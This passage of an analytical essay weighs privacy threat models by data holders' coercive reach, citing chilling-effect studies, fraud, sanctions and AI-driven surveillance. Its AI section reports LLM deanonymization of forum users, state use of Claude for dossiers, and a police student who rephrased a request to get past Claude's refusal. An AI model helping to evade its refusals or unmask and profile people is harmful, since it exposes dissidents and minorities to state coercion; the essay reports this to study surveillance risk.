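None of those dangers depends on China having police power in the United States. During the hearing, Justice Kavanaugh worried that China could collect information on teenagers and use it years later, when some of them worked for the FBI or the CIA. China might then have a motive to target people who did not interest it as teenagers, even though the data about them had not changed.

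Control passed to the American joint venture a year later, and many users worried about their own government instead. The sale probably helped a naval engineer with embarrassing messages, since Chinese intelligence now has a harder time getting them. It did not help an immigrant in Chicago who fears deportation, but it may not have made her much less safe either, because TikTok already had offices in the United States and American authorities could already demand data with a court order or subpoena. She would be in more danger if the new owners gave the government more data than the law required. That worry is understandable, because one of the owners is the database company Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of President Trump, but this tie is not evidence that the owners have done so.

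### Holders who don't exist yet

The formula for expected harm accounts for transfers because it adds up the danger from everyone who may get the data. However, P, the chance that each of them gets it, is hard to estimate.

Nearly all the danger from a register can come from a future holder. Suppose a well-run democracy keeps a register of a minority's members, and each member has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of suffering force from its present officials because of the register. Suppose also that each year there is a 0.5 percent chance that a hostile government takes power and inherits the files, which adds up to about 14 percent over 30 years. If that government could identify 90 percent of the minority, had a 50 percent chance of wanting to detain any given member, and could reach 80 percent of those it wanted to detain, a member's risk from it over the 30 years would be about 1 in 20.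 The risk from the present officials over the same period would be about 1 in 3,300.

The register accounts for only part of this danger, because a hostile government could also order a new registration, as the Germans did, or ask the neighbours. If it would identify 60 percent of the minority that way, the old files add only the remaining 30 percentage points, an added risk of about 1 in 60. That is still large for a list that probably seemed harmless when officials drew it up. Destroying each record after two years would cut its added risk to roughly 1 in 800, because there would be much less time for anyone to inherit it.

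The amount of data therefore matters more when the data can pass to a new holder. Nobody knows what a future holder will want, so nobody can be sure which details are safe to keep. If each fact on file had an independent 1 percent chance of one day giving someone powerful a reason to hurt the person, the chance that at least one of 50 facts would do so is about 39 percent. Real facts are not independent and most are much less dangerous than this, but the dangerous ones can be hard to recognize in advance. A Dutch clerk recording a resident's religion in 1938 would hardly have thought it could get that person killed.

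Coercive reach still matters in these calculations, but nobody can measure the reach of a government that has yet to take power, and estimates of the chance of a takeover could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The present holder can, however, decide how much data to store.

People can sometimes limit what a new holder learns about them by withholding or falsifying information when the data are first collected. Human Rights Watch interviewed six Afghan judges, and five said they had not given their profession when they signed up for an electronic identity card, in case the Taliban ever got the records. A former deputy commander in the armed forces had listed himself as a farmer.

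## Which harms need no violence?

The Afghan judges who kept their profession off their identity cards feared armed men. But people also hide things from employers, insurers and foreign spy agencies, which can rarely arrest or attack them. In the formula for expected harm, N is the harm such data holders can do without force. The strong claim about coercive reach is hard to defend if N is large and grows with the amount of data they hold.

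### Reading about terrorism after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers revealed PRISM, a programme that gave the NSA access to data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. This gave researchers who study chilling effects a date to compare people's behaviour before and after.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracks views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Monthly views fell 19 percent after the Snowden revelations, from about 2.8 million to 2.2 million.

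Comparing averages can mislead if traffic was already changing, so Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them. He left out the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. The gap was just under 25 percent, and traffic, which had been rising, began to fall. However, traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole dropped by about 15 percent in the same month, leaving roughly 10 points that surveillance could explain. Traffic to articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and port authorities, did not drop significantly.

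The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain a general decline in views, but not why views fell for articles about dirty bombs and not for those about bridges.

A statistician working for the US Justice Department raised a more serious problem after Wikipedia's parent foundation used Penney's results in a lawsuit against the NSA. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, notes that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the public had heard of PRISM. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may have caused the peak, in which case views would have fallen somewhat anyway. Salzberg also followed the articles to 2018 and found no lasting decline. He was on the NSA's side of the case, but news of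 PRISM can't have caused a decline that began before it. Some readers may well have stayed away for a while, but there is little reason to think the chill was permanent.

### Did foreigners hold back too?

Wikipedia's counts don't show where the readers lived. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) has separate figures for the United States and its ten largest trading partners, so it is a better test of coercive reach. If people fear only governments that can arrest them, only Americans should have become more careful after June 2013.

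The study covers Google searches for 282 terms in 2013. Some terms came from the same Homeland Security list, some from volunteers who thought up embarrassing subjects, and some from Google's list of the year's top searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get them into trouble with the US government, a friend and others. "Pipe bomb" scored 4 out of 5 for trouble with the government, and "agriculture" scored 1.05.

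Marthews and Tucker then compared the change in searches for risky terms with the change for other terms, allowing for each term's usual popularity and for weekly swings. Google reports searches on an index from 0 to 100, and the average in this study was 13. Searches for terms with an above-average risk of trouble with the government fell by 3.3 points in the United States and by 1.9 points in the other ten countries. The same comparison around June 2012 showed no effect.

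The fall abroad was about 60 percent as large as the American one, even though the US government could arrest very few of the people searching there. The example of the woman's two files assumed a 900-fold difference in reach. If self-censorship followed reach at all closely, the fall abroad should have been too small to detect.

But the foreign result is shaky. The search terms were in English, so the people who used them in Japan or Brazil were probably unusual, and Google had only a small share of the market in China and South Korea. Vice reported that Germany and South Korea were exceptions to the pattern. StatsChat (2014), discussing an early draft, described a change in the United States but not in other countries. In the five weeks after the news broke, the fall abroad was less than half the American one and could have been due to chance.

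Foreigners may also have feared that somebody closer to home, such as their own government, would get the data from the Americans. Outside the United States, people searched less for things that could get them into trouble with a friend. Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* gives "eating disorder" as an example. The NSA has no reason to tell anyone's friends about an eating disorder, so this looks more like general discomfort at being watched than fear of arrest.

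In June 2013 people learned about the NSA's surveillance, but the agency's data volume and reach did not grow. People fear a database only if they believe it exists, whatever its size, and a false rumour of one could frighten millions. Their fear also depends on what they think the holder wants. Scientific American's *Political Affiliation Influences Our Fear of Data Collection* describes research suggesting that Americans' fear of government surveillance changes with the party in power.

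### The same watcher with different powers

The US government can deport foreign students but not American ones. In 2025 it said it was using AI and other software to keep checking visa holders, and it warned noncitizens that it would police their social media. The Intercept (2025) reports a survey by the United Auto Workers, which also represents many graduate students. Of 770 participants who had heard of the surveillance, 61 percent said they had changed their behaviour, rising to 84 percent among noncitizens. beSpacific's *Labor Unions, EFF Sue Trump Administration to Stop Ideological Surveillance* gives lower figures for a communications workers' union, at over 30 percent of all respondents and over 40 percent of noncitizens.

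The difference is what we would expect if the claim were true, but the government also said it was looking for noncitizens, so its motive differed between the groups as well as its reach. The unions were suing to stop the programme, so the totals warrant some caution.

People outside the United States were also careful. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Someone is watching'* describes a student in Barbados who deleted his X and Facebook accounts after his US visa application was put on hold. The American government could keep him from taking up a master's course in Massachusetts even though it couldn't arrest him in Bridgetown.

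Chinese students abroad have more to fear because their government can reach their parents. Amnesty International interviewed 32 students in Europe and North America. According to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese students abroad can’t escape a ‘climate of fear’*, a third said they lived in a climate of fear, and ten said the authorities had visited their families in China.

Self-censorship seems to be more common where governments are more dangerous. The writers' organisation PEN surveyed 772 writers in 50 countries after the Snowden disclosures. The Intercept (2015) reports that fear of government surveillance had led 34 percent of those in free countries to avoid a topic or seriously consider avoiding it, compared with 61 percent in countries that were not free. The difference is smaller than one might expect, since a critic's risk of prison must differ between these countries by far more than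 a factor of two. But taking part was voluntary, and the most frightened writers in repressive countries may have declined.

An experiment could separate the effect of coercive reach from the other effects of being watched by telling some people that their own government might be watching and others that a foreign one might be. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to do this. The closest recent one, Karpa's *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (2026), tests only the effect of surveillance by people's own government. Karpa surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan and reminded a random group that the government might be able to see what they did online. The reminder raised self-censorship on sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The effect was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who didn't. Telling people that encryption protected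 their answers made no measurable difference.

The Kazakh government can arrest any of these people, yet the reminder had only a small effect on the average respondent. Many had probably already assumed that the government was watching.

### Blackmail and recruitment

A foreign intelligence service could use stolen personnel files to blackmail officials, but this seems to be an uncommon way to recruit spies. In a 2017 study for the US Defense Department, Katherine Herbig examined 209 Americans involved in espionage since 1947. Money and divided loyalties were common motives, and coercion was rare. The study could include only known cases, though, and people who give in to blackmail have a strong reason to hide it.

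Friendly approaches are easier to make in bulk. In October 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. Such spies often pose as recruiters or consultants on networking sites. They don't need the power to arrest anyone. A bigger dataset gives them more people to choose from, and knowing who has both a security clearance and large debts would help them choose.

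### Fraud

Fraud is the clearest case of a harm that grows with data volume. A thief with a million card numbers doesn't need to know who the owners are or where they live. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 23.9 million Americans suffered identity theft in 2021 and lost $16.4 billion, an average of about $690 each. The estimate comes from a household survey, so it includes victims who never went to the police.

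More detail about each person can also help a fraudster choose whom to approach. In January 2021 the marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million to settle a criminal case. Its employees had sold data on more than 30 million Americans to people running mail fraud schemes, many of which targeted the elderly. Epsilon used records of people's past purchases and responses to predict who would answer the next letter.

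### Hiring and persuasion

A single fact can be enough for discrimination. Alessandro Acquisti and Christina Fong invented job candidates, gave them social media profiles and applied on their behalf to more than 4,000 American employers. Some profiles suggested that the candidate was Muslim and others that he was Christian. The applications did not mention religion, so employers could learn it only by looking the candidate up. The Muslim candidate got 13 percent fewer interview invitations than the Christian one. Nationally, this gap could have been due to chance, but it was clearly larger in more conservative areas. The researchers found no such difference between a gay candidate and a straight one.

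A hundred more facts about the Muslim candidate would probably have made little difference to an employer who had already rejected him. But it mattered a great deal who saw the profile, because the employer could refuse him a job and a spy in another country could do nothing with it. Discrimination therefore supports the idea that danger depends on the holder's power over the person, though the employer's power involves no force. Banks and insurers have the same kind of power when they refuse a loan or raise a premium.

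More data about each person may make targeted persuasion only slightly more effective. In a 2023 study, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested political messages on Americans and used the results to predict which message would work best on whom. On one of two policy issues, targeted messages changed opinions at least 70 percent more on average than the alternatives, but on the other they had little advantage. Choosing messages by one trait, such as party, worked as well as combining several. A campaign can still send its messages to millions of people, so the total effect grows with the number of people on file.

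### Judges without bank accounts

In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on eight judges and three prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, mainly over its investigations of Israelis and Americans. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the list, told Le Monde that companies such as Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France a few hours after he made it. Banks outside the United States often go along with American sanctions because they need access to dollars. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court.

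No American officer had touched any of the judges. The US government needed almost no data about them, since their names are on the court's website, but it did need power over the companies they depended on. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for breaking US sanctions, and other banks presumably saw the risk of doing the same.

The purpose was to change what the court did, which is a reason to widen coercive reach to include the power to cut someone off from money and services. A threat model that left out this power would be useless to a judge in The Hague.

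However, the wider definition would weaken the strong claim, because data holders would differ less in their reach. In the example of the woman's two files, suppose the foreign government could also close her accounts, with a 0.3 chance of success, while the local police had a 0.9 chance of reaching her. The ratio between their chances would fall from 900 to 3. Reach would then matter only a little more than identification, where the foreign government has a 1.8-fold advantage. The example also assumed that the two kinds of harm were equally severe, which would no longer be true.

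Private companies would also gain reach. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's groin because a doctor needed to see an infection. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account. He lost his email, photographs and phone number. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account. Google can't use force, as the columnist wrote, but it did the father more harm than the police did.

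If the definition also covered employers, insurers and blackmailers, the claim that danger depends on reach would be impossible to test. Anyone who hurt a person would count as having had reach over them, so the claim would mean only that people are in danger from those who can hurt them. It is better to keep the definition narrow and assess the power to cut people off separately, under N, so that the claim covers less but remains testable.

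The banks obey because the US government can fine them or prosecute their staff, so its sanctions rest indirectly on force. China used Yahoo in much the same way, except that Yahoo handed over records, while the banks closed accounts. A defender of the claim could therefore take a middle position that includes sanctions but leaves out Google's decision about the father, which nobody forced on it. But the definition would then cover nearly anything a state can order a company to do, including to people in other countries, and the difference between local police and a distant power would still shrink.

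### Are these harms milder?

Defenders of the claim can accept all this and reply that harms without force are mostly milder or easier to repair. A bank can refund a stolen payment and a rejected applicant can try another employer, but nobody can give a prisoner back ten years. This is right for the typical victim. The average identity theft in 2021 cost less than many people's monthly rent.

The worst privacy harms can occur even when whoever holds the data has no coercive reach over the victim. American authorities received more than 13,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors between October 2021 and March 2023. The criminals, many of them in West Africa, typically pose as a girl, persuade a boy to send a sexual picture and threaten to send it to everyone he knows unless he pays. The FBI linked at least 20 suicides to these cases. The blackmailers had no coercive reach over the boys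 and very little data, often just a picture and a list of friends.

Suicides have also followed larger leaks, though it is harder to know how many the leaks caused. In 2015 hackers published the records of more than 30 million accounts on Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. John Gibson, a pastor in New Orleans, killed himself six days later, and his wife said that his note mentioned the site. In Finland, a hacker stole the records of about 33,000 patients of the psychotherapy company Vastaamo and in 2020 demanded money from individual patients. A lawyer for the victims said that relatives of patients who had killed themselves had contacted her. At Finland's usual rate, about four in 33,000 people would die by suicide each year anyway, and the rate among therapy patients is probably higher. But publication could clearly be devastating for patients who had told a therapist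 things they had told nobody else, and a court cannot undo the disclosure once strangers have read the records.

Fraud can also ruin people. In 2023 nearly 6,000 Americans over 60 told the FBI that they had each lost more than $100,000. Many had sent the money themselves after being deceived. A 75-year-old has little time to earn it back. Some of these frauds begin with a message to a random number and need no personal data.

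Whether a loss can be repaired often depends on the law. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to refund up to £85,000 to customers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer. American banks usually don't have to, so a victim in the US can permanently lose retirement savings that a British bank might have had to refund.

Small losses also add up. US federal law allows up to $50,000 in compensation for each year of wrongful imprisonment. If the true harm is ten times that, the $16.4 billion that Americans lost to identity theft in 2021 was about as bad as wrongly imprisoning 33,000 people for a year. The strong claim leaves out this very large harm. But by the same measure, holding a million people in Xinjiang's camps for a year was 30 times worse, even counting only their lost freedom.

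## How does AI change identification and reach?

Officers using Xinjiang's policing platform got far more alerts than they could properly investigate. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a file, compare it with others and write up the result in seconds. A security service that uses these models can learn far more from the data it already has.

In the formula for expected harm, this could raise I, the chance of identifying someone, and M, the chance of having a motive to act. AI also raises P, the chance that a holder gets the data, by helping thieves. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a hacker who apparently worked for the Russian state and used AI throughout his operations. He took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.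 AI's effect on R, the chance of reaching someone with force, is harder to judge because force still mostly requires people nearby.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models Reddit comments and asked them to guess details such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. Removing obvious clues from the text did little to prevent correct guesses. But knowing someone's city, age and job usually isn't enough to identify them, because many other people match the same description.

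By 2026 models could often supply the name as well. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the names and links, gave the agent a summary of each person's writing, and let it search the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a correct name cost about $1.50 to $6.

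These people were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent apparently named 9 of 33 scientists and got two wrong, but nobody could be certain of the matches.

Police may also want to find the anonymous account of a known person, such as a teacher they distrust. Lermen and colleagues tested this by searching for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among some 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they tuned the system so that 99 percent of its answers were right, it found 45 percent of the owners' accounts. An older method without language models found 0.1 percent. They estimate that the system would find about 27 percent among 100 million accounts if one wrong answer in ten were acceptable, though this goes far beyond what they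 tested.

The amount people had written mattered a great deal. In a test on Reddit discussions of films, researchers split each user's comments into two sets and tried to match them. They succeeded for 3 percent of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and for 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. AI therefore makes large amounts of data more dangerous in one respect, because a long trail of harmless remarks can now be enough to identify someone.

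In the earlier example, the police could not find the writer who attacked the ruler under a false name until a website gave them a phone number. Now they might need only the articles. If a model had a 5 percent chance of naming such a careful writer, the value of I would rise from 0.0001 to 0.05. The chance of arrest would rise 500-fold, even though the police had no new data or officers.

### The cost of reading a million conversations

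A secret police force once needed a large staff to use the information it collected. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees, roughly one for every 180 East Germans, in addition to its informers. It could easily record a phone call, but somebody had to listen to the recording before it was useful.

If a security service recorded a million ten-minute calls, listening to them all would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for 83 people. At $5 an hour, their wages would come to about $830,000.

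A ten-minute call contains about 1,500 words, or 2,000 tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. Suppose a model reads each transcript and writes a 200-token summary. The table uses prices for two OpenAI models from overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol Pro costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, costs $0.03 and $0.13.

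| Who reads the calls | Cost of a million calls | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|
| People earning $5 an hour | about $830,000 | 83 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol Pro | $6,000 | 0.6 cents |
| gpt-oss-20b | $86 | less than 0.01 cents |

Human listeners would cost about 140 times as much as the larger model and nearly 10,000 times as much as the small one. The hourly wage is a guess, and the table leaves out the cost of turning speech into text. If the larger model reasoned at length, it might write ten times as much, which would raise its cost to $24,000. The small model would also miss more, especially in slang or dialect. Even so, these factors are unlikely to close the gap.

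The service can also search the transcripts again whenever it has a new question. After a protest, it could look for everyone who had mentioned the square in the previous month, for another few thousand dollars at most. Cheap reading raises M because it can give the service a motive to act on conversations that nobody would have heard before.

### What police use the models for

As of October 2025, there was little public evidence that security services relied on models such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had used ChatGPT to plan surveillance tools and research critics. According to IT Brew (2025), these users had asked for help with designs and promotional material but had not used ChatGPT for the monitoring itself.

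Anthropic's September 2026 report describes much more routine use. At a Chinese intelligence unit that deals with religious affairs, a single office used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once needed many teams of analysts. Its targets included Catholic cardinals and Tibetan Buddhists, and each file had a place for facts that could be used as leverage. An Iranian organisation, which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts.

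In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. It can recognise a speaker's voice after they change cards, and it flags people who use encryption. Anthropic banned the consultant, but this did not stop the platform, which runs on other models on the government's own computers.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. He is probably right about the groups, since the targets were mostly dissidents and minorities these governments had always watched. But an office that can investigate thousands of people a month will reach individuals it would once have considered too unimportant to investigate. In another Chinese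 case, a police academy student used Claude to name ten private citizens for what the authorities call "control", which can mean a coercive summons or close monitoring.

AI also makes it harder to avoid censorship with coded language. Chinese internet users have long written "May 35th" for June 4, the date of the Tiananmen Square killings, because a simple keyword filter misses it. In *Yaqiu Wang on Surveillance, Censorship, and Emerging Technologies in the PRC* (Feinberg, Wang and Patja, 2026), the human rights advocate Yaqiu Wang explains that AI can increasingly recognise such references. But censors have banned so many nicknames for Xi Jinping that people now suspect that "him" means the president, and censors can't ban that word. Wang also thinks Chinese surveillance may be less effective than it seems because the country isn't free. One possible reason is that frightened people write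 little that reveals what they think.

AI companies that report misuse can see only what their own customers do. They publish the most notable cases and want to look vigilant. Still, they probably see only a small part of the misuse, because the Chinese police seem to rely largely on models they run themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish internal reports. Those reports mentioned experiments with two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen. They also mentioned 300 people working on covert influence operations in a single province, so AI had not replaced the staff there.

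### Israel's recordings of Palestinian calls

The Israeli army has had bulk data, AI and overwhelming local force at the same time. In late 2021, Microsoft's chief executive met the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, and supported a plan to give the unit its own area in Microsoft's cloud. According to *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), the unit then stored recordings of millions of mobile phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. People involved spoke of "a million calls an hour".

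Listening to every intercepted call would take about 730,000 full-time listeners if each call lasted ten minutes and the rate never dropped. That is more people than serve in Israel's armed forces, including reservists. The calls were probably shorter on average, but no army could have listened to more than a small part of them. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance* reports that the military transcribed and translated what it intercepted, then cross-checked it with its own AI systems for choosing airstrike targets.

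One source told the Guardian that when officers wanted to arrest someone and had no good reason, they looked for one in the stored calls. The more calls there are on file, the more likely officers are to find an excuse.

The best-known Israeli target list came from a system called Lavender. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. That would be up to 3,700 people. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that analysts consult. It is unclear how much the list depended on the stored calls.

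Israel could already bomb almost any building in Gaza, but finding targets had been slow. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year there, and that another AI system had produced 100 a day. Some of that increase may reflect looser standards for what counts as a target. But if his figures are even roughly right, Israel had used only part of its reach because it didn't have enough names and addresses.

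Microsoft reviewed its records after the Guardian's investigation, and on September 25, 2025 it cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, confirmed "elements" of the reporting, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. The unit had apparently already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the first story, and planned to transfer them to Amazon, according to a Guardian report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

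Microsoft could take away the tools but not the data. The recordings had been stored in the Netherlands, where the local police had no interest in the callers and no way to reach them. The danger came from an army thousands of kilometres from the servers, so where a company stores data can be a very poor guide to where the danger lies.

### Innocent people on the list

Even a very accurate system flags mostly innocent people when its targets are rare. Suppose it flags 99 percent of the people the police want and correctly clears 99 percent of everyone else. In a city of a million people where one in 10,000 is a target, there are 100 targets, and the system flags 99 of them. But it also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999. Less than 1 percent of the people flagged are targets.

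A second check would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. Another 99 percent accurate test would then leave 98 targets and 100 innocent people. But a second model given the same transcripts will tend to misclassify the same jokes.

Finding the owners of anonymous accounts has the same problem. In the LinkedIn test, every person had an account among those searched. Lermen and colleagues point out that a match is likely to be wrong when few of the people have an account to find. Their system named the wrong account for about one person in 220. If the police ran it on 100,000 people, of whom only 1,000 had an account to find, and it performed as it did in the test, it would match about 450 people correctly and link about 450 others to accounts that aren't theirs. About half of its matches would be wrong, compared with about 1 percent in the test.

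The harm from these mistakes depends heavily on the holder's reach. A foreign intelligence service that wrongly flags 9,999 people mostly wastes its analysts' time. If the police in the example detained two thirds of the people flagged, as officials in southern Xinjiang did in one week, they would lock up about 6,700 innocent people along with 66 targets. For an innocent person, I therefore has to include the chance that the police mistake them for someone else, and more data about strangers can raise that chance.

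### Messages that somebody may read later

Encryption protects intercepted messages from most of this reading as long as the government can't decode them, but that protection may not last. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) names no algorithms and describes no immediate threat to the public. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use.

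The US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Newer encryption standards do not share the weaknesses, and both companies plan to switch to them in the first half of 2027. But switching protects only what people send afterwards, not the copies a spy agency already has.

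Suppose a Saudi exile in Toronto sent encrypted messages to a cousin in Riyadh in 2024, and a government that intercepted them learns to decrypt them in 2030. The cousin may still live within reach of the Saudi police, and neither of them can take the messages back. The messages are buried among billions of others, but this no longer protects the cousin because AI models can read the whole archive. However, only a small circle of people knows which encryption algorithms are weak, so the discovery of those weaknesses may not affect private messages at all.

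### Can AI bring force closer?

Much of the coercion described in OpenAI's 2026 report required people to be physically present. Its source, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, described police arresting and interrogating a young woman in China over a tweet supporting Taiwan. The user also described plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then spreading photos of them online as if the posters were genuine. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but it found online activity that matched some of the user's other claims.

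Chinese operators lacked coercive reach over a dissident who was apparently in the United States, so they posed as American immigration officials and warned that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. The deception works because American immigration officials can detain people. A language model that writes fluent official English makes such a threat easier to produce and more convincing, but the target could end it by calling a lawyer.

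AI can also help a state find people who are already within its coercive reach. A Chinese operator, probably a contractor, used Claude to profile and recruit people with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. He spoke no Arabic, so the model wrote his messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. He looked in particular for people with family in Xinjiang. Claude could help him find them, but Anthropic observes that he could use their relatives as leverage only with the help of the security agencies inside China.

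AI could also be used to impersonate relatives. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission warned that criminals were using cloned voices to pose as family members in trouble. Anthropic found that an operation linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 posts by an activist and then chat with his contacts under his name. The contacts apparently did not know that Claude was writing. A government could combine these methods to fake a call from an exile's mother and persuade him to fly home, where the police could arrest him. No such case seems to have been documented, although voice cloning and AI impersonation in chats are both already in use.

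In November 2020 a machine gun on a parked pickup truck killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist. The New York Times later reported that an Israeli operator had fired it by satellite from more than 1,000 miles away, and that AI had corrected for the signal delay and the truck's shaking. Agents still had to smuggle the gun into Iran in pieces and park the truck in the right place. Armed drones that recognise their own targets may need less help from people on the ground, and armies already use drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target. The idea that a state could use target-recognising drones cheaply against ordinary exiles is still a forecast. The drones would also be flying in another country's airspace, and its government might treat the attack as an act of war.

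The most serious forecast is that machines could replace the people who carry out repression at home. People can refuse orders. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders obeyed. But a ruler always has to worry that many officers will refuse together. Machines that simply follow orders would remove that worry, though no government has yet replaced its riot police with robots.

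Malian law requires the authorities to get a court order before obtaining certain surveillance records, so a clerk at a phone company could refuse to hand them over without one. The consultant in Mali had the warrant check removed from the part of the platform that writes dossiers, so the clerk no longer receives a request that he or she could refuse.

Models can refuse too. Claude at first declined to write the report that named the ten Chinese citizens, but the student rephrased the request and got the report. A police force can also replace a model that refuses with one that doesn't, and the new model won't have any information about the refusal, which a human replacement might hear about from colleagues.

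### Names are plentiful, officers are not

Suppose a country has 5,000 anonymous critics of the government, and its police can arrest and hold 1,000 people a year. If the police can identify only 50 of the critics, they will arrest 50. If language models then let them identify 2,500, they will arrest 1,000, because they lack the officers and cells to arrest more. An identified critic's chance of arrest would drop from 100 percent to 40 percent, so R falls even though total arrests rise twentyfold. After that, more data would affect only whom the police arrest, as under Xinjiang's quotas.

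So far, AI has mostly made reach the scarcer factor. In some cases it has cut the cost of reading and identification by 99% or more, while an arrest still takes officers, a vehicle and a cell. A government can expand its reach, as Xinjiang's did by building camps, but that costs far more than renting a model.

Because reach is scarce, the strong claim also becomes more accurate when comparing holders of data. Local police and a foreign spy service can now buy much the same ability to identify people for a few dollars a name, so they differ mainly in motive and reach. But the critics in the example are in far more danger than before, even though their police have no more reach.

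AI is most likely to make coercion easier by automating threats. Iran's app already sends warnings to women's phones without an officer writing them, and a language model could send each critic a message that quotes their private conversations. If every arrest made such warnings credible enough to silence ten other people, 1,000 arrests could silence 10,000. These threats work best for a government whose police are nearby, so they would widen the gap in reach between local police and distant spies. Cheap drones that could find and kill a chosen person abroad would narrow that gap, and coercive reach would then be a much weaker guide to which data holder to fear.

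## How should threat models for AI surveillance change?

Current rules on sensitive data and AI mostly limit how much data someone may share or which techniques they may use. Few depend on whether whoever uses the data could arrest the people in it.

### What existing rules count

A US Department of Justice (2025) rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, bases its limits on the number of people whose data is involved over a 12-month period, but it also specifies which holders it is meant to stop. American companies may not sell large sets of Americans' data to buyers in six countries or closely tied to them. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Targeting Bulk Sensitive Personal and U.S. Government-Related Data* (2025) lists the countries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Companies must also take security measures before giving such buyers access through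 a job, an investment or a service contract.

| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other detailed molecular data, such as on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Faces, fingerprints and other biometrics | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device code | 100,000 people |

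Removing the names or encrypting the data doesn't lift these limits. They apply to any amount of data marketed as being about government employees, and to any number of location records from certain sensitive government sites.

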